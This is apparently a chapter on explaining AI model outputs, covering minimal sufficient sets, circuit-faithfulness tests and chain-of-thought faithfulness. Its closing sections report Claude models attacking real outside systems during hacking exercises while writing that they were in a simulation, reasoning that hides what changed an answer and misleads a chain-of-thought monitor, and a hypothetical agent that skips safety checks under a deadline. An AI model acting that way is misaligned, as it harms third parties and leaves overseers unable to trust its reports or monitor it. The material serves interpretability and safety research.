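This answer correctly leaves out the postcode and the weights. Unlike a minimal sufficient set, it includes both duplicate causes, but it doesn't show that either alone would have been enough to produce the output.

The answer also describes her finances more abstractly than the form does, which Krickel and colleagues count as an advantage. They discuss the explanation that mental decline in Alzheimer's disease occurs because the brain regions that are normally best connected lose their central place in the network. Listing every connection in each patient's brain would add nothing relevant, because the patients have the loss of centrality in common. Gao and Gao use the same kind of abstraction when they describe their reader heads as a population.

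What counts as "relevant" is still unclear. Almost every physical detail affects some aspect of a result, so an explanation that included all of these details would go down to quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible solution from the philosopher James Woodward, which is to leave out fine details that make no further difference once we know a coarser fact. For example, suppose the bank turns a year of payslips into a single yes or no for steady income. Once we know the answer was yes, the payslips make no further difference to the model's decision, so an explanation of that decision can omit them.

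### Which parts and which level

To compare two mechanisms, we first have to decide what their parts are. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, shows how much freedom we have in choosing them by comparing four descriptions of how a nerve cell releases neurotransmitter after being exposed to it. The textbook description follows the opening of channels in the membrane and the flow of ions along the cell. The second replaces some of these steps with a vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the exposure but has no effect on the release. The third divides the cell into quarters, each of which changes the state of the next, and the fourth tracks every atom.

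All four descriptions are accurate and connect the input to the output through organised parts, but only the textbook one is a good explanation. Franklin-Hall says the vibration description makes a causation error, the quarters description a carving error, and the atoms description a zooming error. She argues that mechanists haven't found a rule that excludes these errors.

Quarter-cells are hard to exclude. Craver suggests that real components should be detectable with different instruments, useful for changing other things, present under normal conditions and stable in their properties. Quarter-cells can meet all four criteria. He also proposes a mutual manipulability test, which counts a part as a component if changing it can change the behaviour of the whole and triggering that behaviour can change the part. Quarter-cells pass this test too. We could insist on the parts that biologists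 use, but Franklin-Hall objects that this reports scientists' choices without explaining what makes those choices good.

We could make the same mistake with GPT-2 small by dividing its twelve layers into four blocks of three. Patching a block can change the output, and changing the prompt changes the activity in every block. An account in which each block passes its results to the next would be useless, even though it would be accurate and have only four parts. It would probably also be minimal, since we probably couldn't remove any block without changing the answer. The number of parts is therefore informative only if the parts are well chosen, and neither minimality nor an intervention test guarantees this.

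Zooming also raises the question of where to stop. Many mechanists think we should explain a system only by its immediate components. Franklin-Hall asks why, if taking a system apart improves the explanation, taking the components apart wouldn't improve it further. Kohár and Krickel would stop at the points where an intervention would produce the result with the least effort. They don't detail what counts as least effort, but Krickel and colleagues think it may well depend on the available tools, which would make the stopping point partly practical. That seems right for AI models. Our applicant can change her debt but not the model's weights, so her explanation can stop at the fields of the form. An engineer who can edit the weights has a reason to go further.

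### How leaving out detail can add information

Bradley (2020), in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that shortening an explanation can add information, depending on which part is shortened. An explanation has a base, which states the facts of the case, and a link, which connects facts of that kind to the result. In one example, a conductor is annoyed because Bob coughed, but anybody's cough would have annoyed him. "Bob coughed" is a more informative base than "someone coughed", but "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is a more informative link than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers more cases. The most informative explanation therefore mentions Bob in the base but not in the link.

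The link "if an applicant has a guarantor, a steady income and low debt, the model approves her" covers two of the sixteen possible loan forms. Shortening the condition to "has a guarantor" extends it to eight. If we add a second link with the condition "has a steady income and low debt", the two together cover all ten forms that the model approves. A minimal sufficient set gives us a link that would become false if we shortened its condition any further.

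On this view, we don't have to choose between a minimal set and a detailed account, because we can put all the facts about our applicant in the base and keep the links minimal. Bradley's preference for information doesn't by itself exclude the applicant's postcode from the base, since it is true and adds information. But including it would do little harm, because the applicant could see from the links that it made no difference.

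Vague descriptions don't get the same benefit. Bradley contrasts two ways of generalising the fact that cyanide kills. Widening it to cyanide's whole chemical group gives a stronger law, while replacing "cyanide" with "poison", which we define by its harmful effects, gives a weaker one. "She met the bank's criteria" is like "poison". It is short and covers everybody the model approved, but the resulting law, "the model approves anyone who meets the criteria", is almost empty.

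Proportionality is the philosophers' term for the right amount of detail in a cause. In Stephen Yablo's standard example (1992), a pigeon that has learned to peck at red cards pecks at a scarlet one. "The card was red" is proportional. "The card was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, and "the card was coloured" is too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a green one. This applies the idea of a minimal sufficient set within a single fact. We weaken the description until any weaker one would no longer be sufficient for the result, as Strevens does when he removes details from a premise.

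We can experiment on a model to find the proportional description of a cause, which includes the details that affect the output and leaves out the rest. When Gao and Gao replaced a complaint in a prompt with a different complaint, the model's answer hardly changed, but replacing it with a compliment changed the answer a lot. The proportional cause is therefore that the sentence was a complaint, and quoting its exact words would add unnecessary detail.

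These arguments recommend leaving out different things, such as unneeded parts, fine physical detail or a specific shade of red. In *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, Clarke argues that philosophers only seem to agree that abstract explanations are better, because they have four different kinds of abstractness in mind.

### Compact proofs

In 2024, Gross and colleagues proposed a way to measure what we gain from an explanation. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, researchers turn the explanation into a program that examines the model's weights and proves a minimum for the model's accuracy over a range of inputs. The guarantee is tight if this minimum is close to the true accuracy, and the proof is compact if checking it takes little computation. A better explanation should make the guarantee tighter, the proof more compact, or both.

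A brute-force proof is one extreme. It runs the model on every input, repeating the straightforward explanation each time, so it gives an exact guarantee but requires the most computation. An explanation reduces that computation by letting the proof cover many inputs at once.

Suppose that the loan rule is also the bank's written policy, and we want to prove how often the model follows it. For people with a guarantor, one argument covers all eight forms, because the guarantor's neuron is enough to reach the threshold. We can extend the proof one case at a time:

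| Case added to the proof | Cases so far | Forms guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 8 of 16 |
| No guarantor, unsteady income | 2 | 12 of 16 |
| No guarantor, steady income, high debt | 3 | 14 of 16 |
| No guarantor, steady income, low debt | 4 | 16 of 16 |

Checking four cases gives the same guarantee as running the model on all sixteen possible forms, and the difference in work grows with the size of the form. Adding ten yes-or-no fields with weights of zero would raise the number of possible forms to 16,384, but the proof would still need only four cases, plus a check that the new weights are zero.

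Bad explanations also score worse on this measure. If we thought that only the guarantor mattered, we could still prove the first case. But we would know nothing about the neuron for income and debt, so for everybody without a guarantor we would have to allow it any activation from 0 to 1, and the guarantee would stay at eight forms. If we added a redundant part, such as the postcode, we would have to prove each case twice, once for each kind of postcode.

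This gives us a reason to want non-redundancy when we explain how a model behaves in general, but little reason to want it when we explain a single output. The log already proves that the model approved our applicant, and it takes only one run to produce. An explanation saves work only if it also covers other inputs, as the guarantor does by ensuring approval on eight forms.

Later work has continued to use the method, which could be especially useful when explanations conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a case that Wu and colleagues pointed out in 2024, in which two teams studying the same algorithmic task proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model. Both explanations looked valid, and the field had no agreed way to choose between them. Converting both into proofs would at least show which gives a better guarantee for its length.

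As of 2025, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models. Such models store many internal features in overlapping patterns of activity, so each feature adds a little noise to the others. A worst-case proof has to allow for all this noise pushing towards the wrong answer, so its guarantee can be too low to be useful.

### The same approval, question by question

For our applicant's approval, we have both kinds of explanation in full. Her minimal sufficient sets are the guarantor alone and her steady income with low debt. The mechanistic account consists of the two neurons, their weights and the threshold of 1. Which is more useful depends on the question:

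| Question | From the minimal sets | From the mechanistic account | Which to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have changed the result? | Losing the guarantor and either the steady income or the low debt | Silencing both neurons | Minimal sets, if we have them all |
| What will happen on new inputs? | Approval for every form that contains either set | A result for any values, including invalid ones | Minimal sets within the range we searched, the mechanism outside it |
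| What should we edit? | The fields involved | The weights to change and the effects of changing them | The mechanism |
| Was the reason acceptable? | The facts that would have been enough | The facts that the model used | Both, along with a standard for good reasons |
| Was there a backup? | Two separate routes to approval | Whether both routes were active | Minimal sets to find it, the mechanism to identify it |

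The minimal sets are better for explaining what would have changed the result, because they concern things our applicant can change. But we need both sets, because citing only the guarantor doesn't show that she could have got the loan without the guarantor.

A minimal set may not apply to new inputs. We found her two sets by a search that only tried 0 or 1 in each field. Suppose a clerk mistakenly types 5 in the low-debt field for someone with an unsteady income and no guarantor. We can't predict the output from the minimal sets, because the search never tried a 5. But we can calculate from the weights that the neuron for income and debt will have an activation of 0 + 5 − 1 = 4, and that the model will approve the loan.

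A simplified mechanistic account would have wrongly predicted a refusal here if it had described the neuron as checking for a steady income and low debt, which is how the neuron behaves on every valid form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that we can only interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision, and add that the right precision depends on what we want to do. A rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but a guarantee about its behaviour may need a much more exact one.

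Editing requires the mechanism because we have to know where to make the change. Suppose the bank decides that a guarantor should count only for applicants with low debt. The minimal sets show which fields are involved but not how to alter the network. The weights show that we only need to connect the low-debt field to the guarantor's neuron with a weight of 1 and subtract 1 from that neuron's total. They also show that this won't affect anybody who qualifies through income and debt.

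Neither explanation can settle whether the reason was acceptable, because that depends on the law or the bank's standards. If postcodes are forbidden, an auditor should start with the minimal sets for every applicant. If the postcode is in none of them, it never affects a decision. If it is in one of our applicant's sets, the auditor needs the mechanism to tell whether the model used it in her case. Both explanations can also miss what happened before the model ran. If the bank had guessed from her postcode whether her income was steady, the model would have received only the guess. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about language models, which usually run inside larger systems that an account of the model alone doesn't cover.

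The last question is whether the guarantor was a backup. The two minimal sets share no members, so there was a second route to approval. But the sets are the same for the original model and the rewritten program, so we can't tell from them whether that route was active. The log of our applicant's run wouldn't reveal the backup in the rewritten program either, because the program never reached the guarantor field. An attribution graph has a similar gap, since it leaves out inactive features. To find a backup, we need the instructions the program would have followed if the first check had failed, or an experiment that makes it fail.

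## Testing an explanation for gaps and surplus

An explanation has a gap if it leaves out something the output depended on, and a surplus if it names something the output didn't need. Five tests catch most faults of both kinds, and it makes sense to run them in this order:

1. Keep only the named parts, replace everything else, and check whether the output stays the same.
2. From what is left, remove the named parts one at a time, and then in groups.
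3. Go back to the full input or model and remove all the named parts together.
4. Run the same tests on random sets of parts of the same size.
5. Run them again on inputs that the search for the explanation didn't use.

We can run the first three on our applicant's approval. We remove a field by setting it to 0, which means an unsteady income, high debt or no guarantor.

| Facts named | Result if we keep only these | Facts that can then go | Result if we remove all of these |
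|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | refused | – | approved |
| Guarantor, postcode | approved | postcode | approved |
| Guarantor | approved | none | approved |
| Steady income, low debt | approved | none | approved |
| Guarantor, steady income, low debt | approved | any one of the three | refused |

No explanation of this approval can pass all three tests. Removing the named facts causes a refusal only if they include the guarantor and at least one fact about her finances. But the guarantor alone is enough for approval, so any fact about her finances is surplus. Which test we should let the explanation fail depends on whether we want to know what was enough for the approval or what would have reversed it.

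### Keeping only the named parts

If the output changes when we keep only the named parts, the explanation has a gap. For models that read text, researchers often measure the change in the model's confidence in its answer, s. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer, uses two scores:

sufficiency score = s(whole text) − s(named words only)

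comprehensiveness score = s(whole text) − s(text without the named words)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the model stays confident when given only the highlighted words, and a high comprehensiveness score, because its confidence falls without them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film review that a model rates as positive with a confidence of 0.7. The model's confidence is 0.4 without the highlighted words, so the comprehensiveness score is 0.3. Neither score penalises surplus, so someone who highlights the whole review gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0.

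When we test a circuit, we also have to make sure that we have removed everything outside it. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them, so they test a larger network than the one they report. Makou and colleagues found that this looser test raised the apparent accuracy of their copying circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

### Removing parts one at a time, then in groups

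If we can remove a named part from the kept set without changing the output, that part is surplus. In a large network, though, almost every removal changes the output slightly, so we have to decide how small a change to ignore. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) set this threshold by adding a random path of connections, which they assume does nothing useful, to the circuit and then removing one of the new connections. They repeat this thousands of times. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary unless removing it has a larger effect than at least 90 per cent of these removals.

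Both of the tested GPT-2 small circuits had surplus connections. The indirect-object circuit could lose about 20 per cent of its connections without becoming less faithful. The other circuit, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, could lose about half. Two circuits from much smaller models passed. One of these passed even though it could lose a few connections, because the random additions had almost no effect, so even a tiny effect looked large by comparison.

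Removing parts one at a time can miss redundant parts that can only be removed together, like the two nodes that cancelled each other in the XOR network. Testing every group is rarely possible, since even 26 heads have over 67 million combinations. Finding no redundant parts therefore usually doesn't rule out a removable group that nobody has tested.

### Removing all the named parts

If the model still produces the output after we remove everything listed in the explanation, something else was enough to produce it. That could be a duplicate cause or a backup.

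Researchers sometimes skip this test and treat evidence that a part was sufficient as evidence that it was necessary. *Position: Causality is Key* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which researchers patch a set of components, see the model's behaviour change, and report that those components are the mechanism. The experiment shows that changing the components is enough to change the output on average, but not that the model needed them for any particular output or that no other set would have had the same effect.

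To show that components were necessary for one output, we have to know what the model would have done with the same input without them. This is a counterfactual question, and Joshi and colleagues stress that an answer must specify what we hold fixed. The question is easier to answer for neural networks than for patients, because we can rerun the same input without the components. But the answer still depends on what we put in their place.

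In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence. They treated verbs such as "encodes" as strong causal claims, although some researchers may mean less by them.

Even a large drop in performance can mislead. When Shi and colleagues patched GPT-2 small with activity from an altered prompt, patching the whole model did less damage than patching only the circuit. This happened with both the indirect-object and later-year circuits, but not when they replaced activity with zeros, possibly because a fully patched model gives a coherent answer to the altered prompt, while a partly patched one mixes signals from two prompts.

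Tests of sufficiency and necessity can also rank two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for the two text scores in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Suppose the bank counts a guarantor only if the guarantor owns a house, and our applicant's guarantor does. "Steady income and low debt" is enough for approval, but removing both facts leaves the guarantor route open. "Steady income and a guarantor" isn't enough, because it leaves out the low debt and the house, but removing both facts blocks both routes. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is correct in itself, and that anyone who chooses one must justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. Their main case is the notice that American lenders must send to people they refuse, which has to give the principal reasons.

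### Comparing with random parts and new inputs

Passing these tests means little if randomly chosen parts of the model would pass too. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a circuit of six attention heads in a sixteen-head model that classifies sprays of particles from a collider. The circuit scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 200 random sets of six heads, 8 scored at least as well. If that share holds for all 8,008 possible sets, about 320 of them would match the circuit, so the score alone is weak evidence for choosing these six heads. The paper argues that they also have a clear interpretation, which random sets generally lack.

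*MechRL* (2026) makes the same comparison to check that a circuit's score comes from its particular connections and not just from their number. Shi and colleagues also tested larger random circuits. Their two circuits in GPT-2 small were more faithful than even random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections, so they were far from arbitrary even though they contained surplus.

An explanation may also fit accidental features of the inputs used to find it. For example, the circuits that Tsui and colleagues found for exam questions matched the model much less well on new questions. An explanation of a single output doesn't have to hold for other prompts, so the fair test is to keep the parts it names and vary the rest in ways that the original search didn't try.

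Either way, we need enough tests. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a standard formula for the number of tests that will put the average within a margin ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95 per cent confidence, a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 738 tests, and a margin of 1 point requires 18,445. These margins hold only if we fix the number of tests in advance. Someone who keeps checking the average and stops when it looks good will tend to overstate it, so Asiaee also provides wider intervals that stay valid however often we check.

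### What to put in place of a missing part

All of these tests replace the missing parts with something, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. Suppose we test whether low debt alone explains our applicant's approval. We keep her debt field and replace her income and guarantor fields, again assuming that the bank's applicants are spread evenly over the eight combinations.

| Replacement | What the income and guarantor fields contain | Result |
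|---|---|---|
| Zero | Unsteady income, no guarantor | Refused |
| Mean | 0.5 in each field | Approved |
| Resampled | The fields of applicants drawn at random | Approved three times in four |
| Patched | The fields of one chosen applicant | Depends on the applicant |

Using the mean gives the wrong answer. The first neuron has an activation of 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 and the second also has 0.5, so their sum just reaches the threshold of 1. But no real applicant has a value of 0.5 for steady income or for having a guarantor.

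The other choices also have problems. Setting a component to zero may give it a value it never takes, or one that carries information, as zero does on this form. Resampled values are real but may not fit with the parts we kept. Patching from an altered prompt lets us control exactly what changes but leaves in place whatever the two prompts have in common. This may be why OpenAI's researchers got good scores more easily with patching but more complete circuits with averages in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

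Asiaee therefore treats the replacement as part of the claim. A circuit that matches the model when we swap a tenth of its activity may not match it when we swap half, and a single score hides this difference.

A bad replacement can also make us choose the wrong circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's, then tested its answers on new prompts. With resampled replacements, the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the search method.

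In a separate experiment, they made rival circuits by replacing some of the later-year circuit's connections with an equal number from outside it. The worse circuit scored better in 4.4 per cent of pairs with resampling and in 53.4 per cent with zeros. When zeros led to the wrong choice, the chosen circuit did 25.5 percentage points worse on average. The comparison is slightly biased against zeros, because the test on new prompts always used resampling.

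Geng and colleagues then took 100 of the wrong rankings and gave both circuits back some of the signals they would have received in the intact model. This reversed 96 of the rankings. In 60 cases, restoring about a twentieth of the groups of missing connections was enough. A circuit can therefore score badly because it lacks ordinary background signals, even if it is the better account of how the model reaches its answers.

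### Unnatural inputs and unnatural activity

Removing most of a text can leave fragments unlike anything in the model's training data. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises this known problem with sufficiency scores. If the model becomes less confident, the cause may be the missing evidence or the fragment's unfamiliarity.

Hsia and colleagues showed how easily someone could exploit this. They trained a detector to recognise cut-down texts and placed it in front of a model. Whole texts went to the model as usual, so its predictions and explanations stayed the same. For cut-down texts, the combined system reported whatever confidence would improve the scores. On film reviews, this raised one explanation method's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89. Even explanations made of random words reached a combined score of 0.77 out of 1, while the best of the three real explanation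 methods had scored 0.37 without the detector.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a gentler test, which hides only some of the numbers that represent each word, depending on the word's importance. This keeps the input closer to normal text, though it is still something nobody would write.

Patching components causes the same trouble inside a model. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activity of two neurons, plotted as a point, always falls within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). If we take the first neuron's activity from a run at (1, 0) and put it into a run at (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. But unusual activity can also activate a pathway the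 model never normally uses and produce the expected answer for the wrong reason, as the clerk's mistaken 5 in the low-debt field did in the loan model.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted routes in four language models that were silent on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention produced unusual activity. They then switched the routes off to see which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about pronouns, two common measures of how unusual the patched activity was did worse than chance at identifying those interventions. A better test restricted later neurons to their range in normal runs with the same answer, then checked whether the result survived. Even this test was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

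It is less clear how often this happens in models that nobody has tampered with. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did in one experiment on subject–verb agreement, where Liu and Chen barred the search from using the model's main signal for the task.

### How much the analyst's choices matter

Replacement values are only one of the choices an analyst has to make. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven: the search method, the replacement, the kind of altered prompt, the score, the cut-off that sets the circuit's size, the wording of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published work. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of these options on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit that met the cut-off.

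A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. It said whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether few or many components were involved. Mahale counted how often two analyses led to different statements:

| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
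| Only those that used the same score | 59.4% |
| Only those with circuits of the same size, ignoring size in the statement | 27.1% |

The most common conclusion, in 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour depended on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common, in 28.5 per cent, was that it depended on a few components, mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of the connections that appeared in either.

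Some of this disagreement comes from circuits that we should have rejected anyway. About a third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits gave the right answer only about half the time, so they fail the test in which we keep only the named parts. The circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, but this agreement is uninformative because random circuits of that size led to it too. Circuits that large touch every component in the model.

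When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs, against 42.3 per cent for random circuits. The searches had therefore found something real, but two auditors could still easily file conflicting accounts. Mahale's circuits also tended to get different sentences right, with agreement barely above chance, whereas those of Makou and colleagues were interchangeable. This may be because Makou and colleagues used only one search method. Mahale studied one model and one task, so the figures could be quite different elsewhere.

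### What it takes to certify a circuit

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They make narrower claims and test them much harder. They began with GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate on the indirect-object task.

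In each model, they took the 14 most influential attention heads and tested all 16,384 subsets. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at the end of the prompt with their outputs on a prompt that called for the other name. They counted the subset as sufficient if this switched the model's answer in more than 90 per cent of cases. (Such a subset is closer to a contrastive set than to a sufficient set in our sense.) The smallest sufficient subset had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. With a threshold of 95 per cent, even the five sibling models differed, some needing two heads and others three. Models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore rely on different numbers of heads.

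Larger models have too many subsets and prompts to test them all, so He and colleagues issue certificates. A certificate is a rule that tells us when we have seen enough to assert a claim, with at most a 5 per cent chance of asserting it if it is false. Here is a simple version for the claim that a set of heads switches the answer more than 90 per cent of the time:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
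2. After each success, multiply it by 0.98/0.9, or about 1.09.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.02/0.1, or 0.2.
4. Assert the claim if the score ever reaches 20.

If the true rate is exactly 90 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.98/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.02/0.1) = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. The chance that it reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long we continue. A run of 36 successes is enough to reach 20, but each failure cancels about 19 successes.

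The number of tests needed depends on how far the true rate is from the threshold. By their formula, certifying a set that works 98 per cent of the time takes at least 58 tests on average, compared with about 1,260 for one that works 92 per cent of the time and about 5,230 for one that works 91 per cent of the time.

He and colleagues tried this on seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim, they wrote it down and predicted how many interventions the test would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions was within the predicted range 89 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent error rate, as many as 11 of the 220 could have been wrong on average, but every certified set also passed on a separate sample of prompts.

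Simply measuring success rates on a batch of prompts is much less safe. When the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, this method wrongly passed a set 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

Showing that an explanation has no surplus takes far more tests than showing that it has no gaps. We can show that two heads are enough by finding one pair that works, but to show that two is the minimum, we have to rule out every smaller set. He and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions to test all the single heads in a model, and between 100,000 and 300,000 to test all the pairs. They could therefore establish the exact minimum in only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task that they studied. For recalling capital cities, the minimum was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and three in both a smaller and a larger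 model from the same family.

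## Explaining what a language model said or did over many steps

So far we have explained single outputs, such as an approval or one token. People more often want to know why a chatbot gave certain advice, or why an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself) did something nobody asked for.

A language model usually draws each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. We can explain why an output was likely, but not why the random draw produced it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during simulated hacking exercises because of misconfigured internet access. In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from parts of the same transcript, it continued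 attacking in most runs, so the stop may have been due to chance.

Even a typical text has a low probability. If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. We therefore have to compare probabilities rather than look at one alone. We also have to decide whether we are explaining the exact wording or the claim it makes, because a change to the prompt can make the wording less likely even if the model still makes the same claim.

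Each output also becomes part of the input for the next step. Suppose an agent's instructions mention a deadline. The agent writes a plan to skip the safety checks in 80 per cent of runs with the deadline and 10 per cent of runs without it. Once it has written the plan, it skips the checks 90 per cent of the time, with or without the deadline, and it never skips them without a plan. If we delete the deadline and re-run the agent from just after the plan, the rate of skipping stays at 90 per cent. If we delete the deadline and re-run the agent from the beginning, the overall rate falls from 72 per cent to 9. The deadline explains why the agent skipped the checks, but not why it carried out a plan it had already written.

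Finally, a language model can generate reasons for what it said or did. These reasons are useful evidence, but they are also outputs that need to be explained.

### Which passages an answer came from

When a model answers a question from a set of documents, we can find out which passages it relied on by removing some and checking whether the answer becomes less likely. Researchers call this context attribution. The method in *ContextCite* (2024) works like this:

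1. Split the documents into sources, such as sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of sources and calculate the probability p that the model would still give its original answer. Repeat with other selections.
3. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to predict by adding up scores.
4. Find the scores for the sources that best predict the log-odds when we add up the scores of the sources still present. A penalty pushes most of the scores to zero.

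Each selection takes only one pass because the model scores the existing answer instead of writing a new one. The penalty is reasonable because a few sources are often enough to explain a statement. It also saves work, since 32 random selections were enough in one example with 98 sentences.

A simpler method is to remove one source at a time, but this can miss duplicates. Suppose two reports both give a delivery date, and the model states that date with a probability of 0.95 if it sees either report and 0.05 if it sees neither. Removing one report has no effect. With random removals, the log-odds average 2.9 when the first report is present and 0 when it is absent, so its score is 2.9, and the same goes for the second. We can compare this with a case where the model needs both reports, for example because one gives the dispatch date and the other the delivery time:

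| Score for each report | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one at a time | 0 | 5.9 |
| Random removals (ignoring the penalty) | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Random removals identify the relevant reports whether the model needed one report or two, but the scores are the same in both cases. We can tell the two cases apart by using both methods.

*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for one-at-a-time removal. It can test large blocks of text before single sentences, or use a smaller model to discard unpromising sources first. But testing blocks makes the problem with duplicates worse. If the two reports are in different blocks, removing either block has no effect, and the method may never test the sentences inside them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple formula to predict the effect of removals from how much the model's attention heads attend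 to each source. This avoids most of the removals when explaining a new answer.

All these methods can also miss a source that the model used. If the model had learned the delivery date in training, the answer would stay likely without either report, and both reports would get low scores.

### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Deleting a sentence from this reasoning isn't enough to test its effect, because the model may write the same thing again a line later. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut the reasoning just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They then compared the final answers from runs that kept the sentence with those from runs where the model wrote something with a different meaning. The sentences that affected the answer most tended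 to be those that stated a plan or expressed doubt.

That test can't find a factor the model never mentioned. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) looked for such factors in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Someone reading only the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer, however long the reasoning was.

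Something can also feature prominently in a model's reasoning but have little influence on what the model does. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 acted against outsiders' systems while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

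The later assessment compared the model's reasoning with the evidence it had seen. When separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at each piece of evidence alone, they judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions. It attributed the evidence to the simulation in 72 per cent and didn't address whether it was real in 27 per cent.

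Anthropic's researchers also paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It acknowledged that it might 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7 per cent. Its answers depended partly on who it was told would read them, and some contradicted others. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

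Reasoning like this can mislead a monitor as well as a person. An automatic monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads chains of thought, would have missed this incident because it treated the reasoning as evidence that nothing was real.

### Replaying an episode with one thing changed

We can test whether a stated belief influenced an action by changing the evidence for the belief and checking whether the model still takes the action. Anthropic cut off a transcript shortly before the action, edited what the model had just seen, and ran the model from there many times. When a run lasted several steps, another model simulated the responses of outside systems. A grading model counted how often the action occurred.

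In one replay, the researchers cut the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan and added signs that the systems it had reached were real. The share of runs in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, as before. The rise shows that the model noticed the added signs. Without that rise, the unchanged behaviour might have meant only that the signs were too weak.

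When the researchers added a line stating outright that Mythos 5 had reached the public internet, the model never continued with the original plan, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its belief that it was in a simulation therefore seems to have had some influence, but doubting that belief wasn't enough to make it stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a different reason in its incident. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often, so the assumption did affect its behaviour.

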